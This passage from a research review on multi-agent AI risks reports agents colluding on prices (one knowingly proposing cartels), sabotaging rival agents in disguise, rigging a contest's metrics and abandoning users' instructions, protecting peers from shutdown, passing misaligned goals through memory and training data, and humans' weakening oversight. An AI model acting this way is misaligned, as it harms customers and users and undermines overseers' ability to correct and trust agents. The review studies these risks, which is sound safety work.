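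Anthropic's experiments used copies of one model in nearly identical situations, so they probably show close to the strongest form of the effect. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different developers. It did not give human groups the same tasks, so the experiments don't show how much more alike the agents were than people.

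### Collusion on prices

Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, called Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Agents with a private channel started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the agents had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers.

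Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Sellers who compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, so distinguishing collusion from competition depends on how far that price is above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares the prices set by AI agents with the competitive level. Some agents set a new price every round after seeing the results of recent rounds, including their rivals' prices. When these agents competed with one another, they kept prices well above cost. Other agents chose a pricing plan every 25 rounds, based on a summary of their own past profits, and their prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in law. They conclude that an auditor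 has to look at how a firm uses an agent, including what information the agent receives, as well as at the agent's model and instructions.

The standard theory of repeated games explains why high prices can last without an agreement. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of 1 each round by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, but then a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. Let δ be the value a seller places on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. Keeping the price high is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 1. High prices can therefore last if

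δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The limit is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. A single seller below the limit is enough to start a price war.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also predicts, from its own pricing model, that differences in patience undermine collusion, because the least patient seller has the most to gain from undercutting the others. Copies of one AI model are likely to be equally patient, so they should find it easier to keep prices high.

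Agents running different models collude to different degrees. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, had three models run competing vending machines. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five runs only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

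Fable 5 colluded knowingly. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It often noted that its customers were simulated, so it might behave differently with real ones. Cartels among agents can be fragile. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a later test by the same company, Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed price coordination but broke 11 truces with its rivals.

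### Facts that groups ignore

A group can also reach a bad decision when all its members want a good one. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option. For example, four people choosing between two job candidates might all know the same three strengths of candidate A, while each knows a different strength of candidate B. Each person has more reasons to choose A, but together they know four strengths of B and only three of A. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares groups of agents on such tasks with a single agent that has all the facts. This comparison separates failures of discussion from failures of reasoning.

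Anthropic made the same comparison with groups of four agents choosing between two options, in 400 runs for each model. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85 per cent of runs, but groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. So for most models, discussion did not overcome the misleading facts that all four agents had.

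Human groups have the same weakness, so replacing a committee with agents may not remove it. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and were less likely to find the right answer when the facts were divided among members.

This matters for oversight because only one agent may notice a problem, and the others may ignore its warning, as happened in Shen and colleagues' consultancy teams. An agent may also be unwilling to report another agent's fault. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being given that goal.

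Making agents trust one another more would also make them easier to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. An agent needs to take a lone honest source seriously and also notice when a source keeps contradicting the others.

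### Agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic also staged a conflict based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, so no result could satisfy all three. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched for four hours.

With every model, agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged one another's, sometimes in disguise. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

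That figure reflects only how the conflict ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. A company whose software stopped working in the meantime would still have been harmed.

Agents can also reach a truce without people regaining control. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to intervene. This was the right response, because only the users could say which language they wanted. Anthropic does not report how many truces included such a request. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

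The contest ended the sabotage, and its outcome may have been sensible, but the agents had made a decision that their users should have made. Human oversight would still work if the agents reported the decision promptly and the users could reverse it. Without a report, the users might see only a working program and never learn about the dispute.

### Capability or disposition

Better models might avoid these failures because they are more capable, or because training has given them different dispositions. The hidden-profile results seem to support the first explanation, since Anthropic found that groups did better as models became more intelligent. But single agents of every model could solve the tasks when they had all the facts, so the weaker groups lacked the ability or the inclination to raise a decisive fact and argue for it against a majority. Anthropic concludes that its models understand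 in principle that a consensus can be wrong, but do not act on this without prompting.

Capability helped less in the conflict experiment. Mythos models could reach a truce, but they could also shut out their rivals quickly, and often did so first. In another experiment, groups of agents built a game over 12 hours. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting changes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, from a less powerful line of models, did much shared work with few abandoned changes.

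Collusion depends more clearly on disposition. Fable 5 proposed cartels although it could explain why they were wrong, and it still finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the vending contest. Training appears to have contributed in earlier Claude models. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced their lying and cartels to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, so Anderson overstates the improvement in saying that the behaviour disappeared. Successive models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

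Anthropic's conflict and hidden-profile experiments covered only Claude models, so they cannot show whether other developers' models would behave the same way. Shen and colleagues tested two GPT models and found no consistent ethics gap between teams and single agents. This result is not entirely reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned.

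When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business plans and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but did not change on the news task. On the business plans, the ethics score of teams rose by about 0.50, while that of single agents rose by only about 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Single agents already scored high and had little room to improve. Even so, a developer that tested the two versions only as single agents would have missed nearly all of the improvement in teams.

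## Loops through memory, training data and AI judges

A behaviour can outlast the conversation where it began if an agent records it in notes that the same agent or others read later. It can also persist through training, because developers train new models on what older models wrote and use AI judges to decide which of that writing to keep. An engineer can quickly delete a file of notes, but removing a behaviour from a model's weights takes further training, which may only partly work.

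### Agents that change themselves

A self-evolving agent changes itself after each task in response to feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that change their notes, their model's weights, the tools they build or the order in which they do things. The paper calls changes that lead to unintended harm "misevolution".

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B repair ordinary software bugs for three rounds and turn its attempts into written strategies. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without access to those strategies. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests without the strategies but only 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

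The model's weights were the same in both tests, so deleting the strategies would restore the refusals. It is less clear what about the strategies lowered the refusal rate. The comparison was with an agent that had no notes, so any long text about completing coding tasks might have had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents follow past experience too uncritically. When they told the agent to treat its memories only as reference, the refusal rate rose to 66.9 per cent, recovering a little over a quarter of the drop.

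In a simulated customer-service job, an agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds. Its answers to ten test queries stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each further refund could then earn another rating that confirmed the rule. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the drop well, but a larger test with hand-written histories gave a similar result. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the customer or the firm in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never did so without the histories.

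Notes can also pass a goal to an agent that never had it. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give one agent a misaligned goal that it could not yet act on. They then gave its memory to a second agent with neutral instructions and an unrelated job. When the prompt stated the goal openly, the first agent saved it and the second acted on it in 58 per cent of runs. When the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, this happened in 18 per cent of runs. It never happened when the prompt left out the goal. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work.

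Vaid found much less carry-over when agents handed on written notes, but those agents had only picked up a habit from a teammate. Das and colleagues' first agents had a goal from the start, and some of their prompts hinted that it should reach later sessions. Das and colleagues therefore show that a goal can persist in memory, but not how often an agent would acquire one. They compare memory to the unauthorised message board that agents at OpenAI created in July 2026.

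Changes to the weights built up more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested a training method called Absolute Zero, in which a model learns by inventing coding problems and solving them. The model's share of safe responses to harmful requests fell over 200 training steps, although the invented problems contained nothing openly harmful. In one model, extra safety training raised that share only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before Absolute Zero training.

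Safety can also fall without any model or note getting worse. A program called AFlow searched for the sequence of steps that solved the most coding problems. The sequence it selected makes three separate attempts, then combines them or chooses among them. With it, refusals of harmful requests dropped from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues saw that the last step could favour a more detailed but more harmful answer. Refusals also become rarer if a request is refused only when all three attempts refuse it. If each attempt independently refused 36.3 per cent of the time, all three would refuse about 5 per cent of the time, close to the observed rate. But attempts by one model are not independent, so something else probably contributed.

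### Must safety decay without people?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents that keeps improving itself while cut off from outside correction will inevitably become less safe than it was at the start.

Their model treats the agents in round t as a probability distribution P_t over everything they might write. It compares this with an ideal distribution π*, which gives each possible output z the weight it should have by human standards. The measure of lost safety is

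D = Σ π*(z) log[π*(z) / P_t(z)].

D becomes large when the agents almost never produce something that human standards often call for. In each round, the agents generate N samples, and every agent retrains only on those samples. No new information about π* enters, so the agents' information about human standards can shrink but cannot grow.

That leaves open whether it does shrink, a question Wang and colleagues address through the limits of sampling. A behaviour with probability p is missing from N samples with probability (1 − p)^N, so a batch of 1,000 samples will miss a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs about 37 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that when the samples contain nothing similar to a behaviour, retraining makes it rarer on average, and so more likely to be missing from the next batch too. A refusal that agents seldom need could disappear this way.

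Much depends on what counts as similar. If practice at refusing common harmful requests also preserves the ability to refuse rare ones, agents would have to stop refusing almost all harmful requests before the process could start. The formal result is that isolated systems "typically" degrade, and it applies only once parts of safe behaviour have become that rare. The paper's abstract goes further and calls lasting safety under these conditions "impossible".

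The result also applies only to societies in which every agent retrains in every round, which excludes those that keep an unaltered copy of the original model as a checker. And D rises even when agents collapse into a few bland, harmless replies, so a society can become less safe by this measure without becoming more dangerous.

Wang and colleagues ran two small systems of Qwen3-8B agents for 20 rounds. Both became less truthful and easier to attack. In the system that retrained its weights, the harmfulness of replies under a standard attack rose from an already high 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. These results are consistent with the theory, but 20 rounds with one small model cannot establish that decay is inevitable. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of declining safety for each kind of self-modification it examined, but leaves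 open whether a loop without human input can preserve safety. It also notes that some loops designed for safety use a fixed teacher model, which is close to the case that Wang and colleagues' model leaves out.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can pass on a behaviour that it never mentions. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers the teacher produced. The student also came to prefer owls. This effect, called subliminal learning, appeared when teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when the teacher came from GPT-4.1 and the student from a Qwen model.

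*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. Training on those numbers pushes the student's activity in the same direction, so the student also favours owls. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote, the numbers no longer passed on the preference. Models built on different base models represent concepts in different directions, so numbers written by one pass on little of the preference to another.

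*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a teacher model can also pass on a harmful trait, in this case a tendency to cheat. The researchers altered the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game of chess against a program it could beat only by cheating. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered or randomly altered teacher did so in at most 7.3 per cent. In another experiment, a student partly learned to answer in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Safety tests can more easily miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions.

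The chess students learned from both the numbers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely continuations at each step of the text. In a separate test, a numerical skill did not transfer when the student learned only from the finished text. A company that trains a small model to imitate its own larger one may have these probabilities, but someone who collects text from the internet does not.

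Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further limits on subliminal learning. LoRA is a common, cheap form of training that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, subliminal learning depended on the size of that set and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also largely vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the instructions it had trained with, but in 13 per cent with no instructions. The chess students were also trained with LoRA, so their result is consistent with these limits. Subliminal learning therefore looks most relevant to firms that cheaply adapt a model by training it on output from another copy, and less relevant to text that passes between companies.

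### Stories about good and bad AI

Training text can also influence a model through its explicit content. The internet contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on it might learn that AIs behave this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Two versions received millions of extra documents, about 1 per cent of the training text. One version's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The scenarios came in two sets, and the extra documents covered only one of them.

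| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing ordinary discussion of AI made misaligned choices rarer in both sets, which is good evidence that existing text has some influence. But adding more stories of misconduct had only a small effect, which did not extend to the other scenarios. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which also appeared in the other scenarios.

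The difference persisted after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be a helpful and safe assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained with extra stories of misconduct ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training corrects obvious faults more easily. But Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such stories that increased misaligned choices even after post-training.

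These were small models choosing between two written options, which is quite different from an agent doing a job. The results are still relevant to a common worry about a loop in which reports of misbehaving agents enter the training data and make later models worse. In these models, extra stories of misconduct did little harm by themselves, and developers could counteract the existing stories by adding examples of good behavior. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to stop publishing incident reports.

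### A taste for machine-written text

A judge's largest effects may come from small preferences that it applies many times. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. For products, every model chose the machine-written description more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people.

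The human comparison matters because models may prefer machine-written text for being better. In an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), research assistants preferred GPT-4's summaries of papers 60 per cent of the time, so the models' preference for them may partly reflect quality. The assistants did not prefer the machine-written product descriptions, which makes bias the more likely explanation for the models' preference there. The human-written descriptions were not careless work either, since they came from real shopping sites, where sellers often hire professionals (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025, *Reply to Yu et al*).

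An AI judge might favour its own writing or machine writing in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two in the same data. After adjusting for how much all judges liked each writer and how much each judge liked machine-written text overall, the estimated extra preference for a model's own text averaged 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). If these models favoured their own text at all, the effect was far smaller than their shared taste. Monitoring agents with a model from a different family, as Anderson advises, could therefore help against errors that copies of a model have in common, but would not remove a taste that all the families share.

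In other kinds of judging, models do prefer their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. This comparison holds answer quality fixed, and hiding which model had written an answer made little difference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening CVs preferred those they had written themselves to those written by people or other models. The 2025 abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), puts the bias against human-written CVs at 68 to 88 per cent.

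The results may conflict because the judges were assessing different kinds of text. Two product descriptions present the same facts in different styles, but a medical answer also contains a conclusion. A model grading its own answer would probably reach that conclusion again and count it as correct. Żatuchin makes this point about an older study in which models judged passages that restated their own beliefs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, even when the judges did not write the text.

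If AI judges favour AI-written text, anyone who wants a shopping assistant to pick their product, or a screening program to pick their CV, has a reason to let a model write the pitch. Once most people do this, they gain little from it, but those who cannot or will not use a model are at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of using a model to a tax on taking part in the market.

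Models that edit text for people can also change the opinions in it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B edited people's posts on contested topics, such as feminism and abortion, to improve them. Its edits shifted the posts towards support on every topic except atheism. Models expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked directly, so asking a model for its views would not reveal how it edits other people's. If many people used the same model to polish or summarise their posts, readers would get a distorted picture of what others think, even though every author had approved the text.

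### From one model to the next

Together, these routes could form a cycle. A model produces text, a judge selects some of it, developers train the next model on the selection, and the next model's text goes to the judge. Suppose a share x of a model's outputs has some trait, and the judge is w times as likely to keep an output with the trait as one without it. The share with the trait among the kept outputs is then

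wx / (wx + 1 − x).

Suppose the next model reproduces that share exactly. If 2 per cent of outputs have the trait at first and w is 1.5, the share grows to about 13 per cent after five generations and 54 per cent after ten. The first generation would not look alarming, since it raises the share only from 2 to 3 per cent.

Human writing can limit the trait's spread, much as honest solutions dilute hacks in Hu and colleagues' chains. If half of the training data is human-written and 2 per cent of that half has the trait, the trait's share levels off at about 4 per cent. A rare trait keeps multiplying only if w times the machine-written share of the data, which works like the propagation factor, is above 1. If half the data is human-written, w must be above 2.

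Researchers have demonstrated the links separately. The medical and product studies show that judges prefer some outputs for reasons other than quality. Subliminal learning and Tice and colleagues' experiments show that a model's training text can shape its later behaviour, though subliminal learning happens only under certain conditions. *Preference Leakage* (2025) connects training back to judging. In most of the pairs it tested, a judge favoured student models that had trained on the judge's own output. A model trained this way would score well with that judge even if it had not improved, which would give developers a reason to keep it.

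The closest published case from a commercial system is ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its use rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. At the time, ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. A reward that OpenAI used in training to encourage this personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The mentions spread to answers without the personality and turned up in the data for training GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

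OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop, in which reward made the word more common and training on the model's own output then reinforced it. But OpenAI does not say whether a judge model produced the reward, so the case does not show the whole cycle with an AI judge. OpenAI also does not measure how much the recycled output contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected that model directly.

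The habit was harmless, and people eventually corrected it. Users complained, employees investigated, and OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. It helped that "goblin" is an odd word and easy to count. Even so, about five months passed between the first clear sign in November 2025 and the published explanation in April 2026, and another model entered training in the meantime.

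## Studies of people who supervise AI systems

Users noticed ChatGPT's references to goblins because the word was odd and kept turning up. Most faults in an agent's work are harder to see, so finding them depends on how carefully somebody checks. Evidence on whether people check less carefully, or less well, as they get used to AI comes from experiments, records of real use and measurements of skill. Much of the experimental work comes from medicine, where researchers can mark a doctor's answer right or wrong.

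### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Training in the use of AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with this training could choose whether to consult a language model. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with some errors. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second scored about 14 percentage points lower. For the diagnosis that physicians ranked first, the gap was 18.3 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of the errors rather than of "AI exposure", the explanation given in the newsletter. The trial cannot show how either group would have done without AI.

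Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions help, and a product that made 12 errors in 40 suggestions would probably not stay in clinical use for long.

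Evidence attached to an answer can make people both better and worse at judging it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing the model's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

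Those 23 reversals came mostly from cases in which a source seemed to support the model's wrong answer. When physicians had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. Ignoring sources would also be a bad rule, since the model was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8 per cent of the others.

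The physicians in that study had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. People who approve an agent's work usually see the finished product first, so they may have less of a judgement of their own to defend.

These results raise doubts about what the person adds rather than about using AI, since advice that is right on average still helps. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews randomised trials in which doctors worked with GPT-4 and other models. Some found that doctors did better with a model than without one, but teams of doctor and model did not reliably beat the model alone. This suggests that the doctors' good corrections do little more than offset the times they wrongly overrule or ignore the model.

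*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found that a chatbot influenced specialists less than the experiments would suggest. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's assistance from the notes of those who did not, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The specialists evidently did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but comparing notes cannot show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

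*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that users defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check. This may be the most worrying finding for people who supervise agents, because an agent's work on a large program is much harder to check than an answer to a multiple-choice question about a rash. Explanations do not reliably help users and sometimes raise their trust in wrong answers.

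### Learning a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. The experiments studied how people come to judge wrongly even without an AI's help, which is different from deferring to a wrong answer once.

In the first experiment, 50 people glimpsed groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65 per cent of the time. New participants then did the same task alone and chose "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. Next, they did 300 rounds in which they gave a first answer before seeing the program's. The share of first answers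 that were "sad" rose over these rounds, reaching 61.4 per cent in the last block.

In this experiment, the program amplified the human bias, and people adopted most of the amplified bias. The amplification occurred because the human answers were inconsistent. If 53 per cent of the labels are "sad" and nothing in the faces predicts which ones, a program can do no better than always answering "sad", which is right 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random labels with a 3-point tilt toward "sad", after which it answered "sad" every time. When they used accurate labels with the same tilt, its bias stayed at 3 points.

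When Glickman and Sharot replaced the program with other people, the bias did not grow. It did grow when participants mistook the program for a person or a person for the program, but by less than when they knew they were dealing with a program. So both the consistency of the program's answers and people's belief that they come from a program seem to matter. An accurate program improved people's judgement, so the same process can also act as a balancing loop.

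The experiment covers one round of a possible feedback loop, from people to program to people. The loop would continue only if someone trained the next program on the second group's answers. Developers do something similar when they tune agents on reviewers' verdicts, and hurried reviewers are likely to be inconsistent in the way that made this program exaggerate. The experiment doesn't show whether a modern language model would do the same, because such a model has already learned far more than a program trained on only 5,000 labelled groups of faces.

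### Approvals and interruptions

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how supervision changes with experience outside the laboratory. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

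Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical and reads the same figures as users giving agents more freedom without intervening much more. The size of the shift gives some support to the sceptical reading. A later Anthropic study found that a typical session has about four turns of ten actions each. A user who approves each action makes up to 40 decisions in such a session, while an experienced user interrupts it 0.36 times on average.

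But most of those 40 decisions may be worthless as oversight. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Whether that rate reflects poor supervision depends on how many of the approved actions were harmful. Somebody approving a thirtieth request may also pay less attention than somebody who watches the screen for problems.

The rise in interruptions is hard to interpret for two reasons. Users who review each action before it runs can refuse it, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching faults. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret, because people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions. To decide between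 the two readings, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions occurred and how many of them users stopped.

Some evidence suggests that people can delegate work to AI systems without losing control. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Experts in the subject set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, and were about twice as likely to succeed. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, somebody who delegates the details still has control if they set the goal and can repair the result.

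In that study, Claude judged success from transcripts, and the strictest category also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. But a reward hack also passes the tests, so an expert who accepted one would be counted as a successful delegator.

Human supervision of AI agents is less common on complex tasks than on simple ones. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Anthropic could see only its own side of these systems, so some customers may have had checks that it missed.

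Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people are still heavily involved in producing its code. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures how much the work depended on people, but not whether they understood the code they accepted, since a person can contribute to a change without reading all of it.

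### Personal decisions

*Who's in Charge?* looked for a more personal loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that depended on their values. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

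Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken an action that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, because they exclude people who never realised their mistake or never came back to mention it.

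The finding in *Who's in Charge?* most relevant to feedback loops is that people gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. The paper also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. The model sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer, although its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones. These results are part of the evidence for the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that training on feedback could teach models to weaken people's judgement. A study by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, also supports this argument. It found that flattering answers made people trust and depend on an AI more.

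Between late 2024 and late 2025, the troubling conversations became more common among conversations with user feedback. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the mix of users who left feedback had changed.

The combined rate of moderate and severe cases ranged from about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle to less than 1 per cent for software. The low rate for software doesn't show that programmers supervise their agents well, because the study first screened out purely technical work and looked only for distorted beliefs and surrendered values. It would usually not count a programmer who approves code without understanding it, or one who has forgotten how to write it.

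### Do people lose the skill to check?

A supervisor who seldom does the work may become worse at judging it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. In these unaided examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after.

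The drop was statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) and persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

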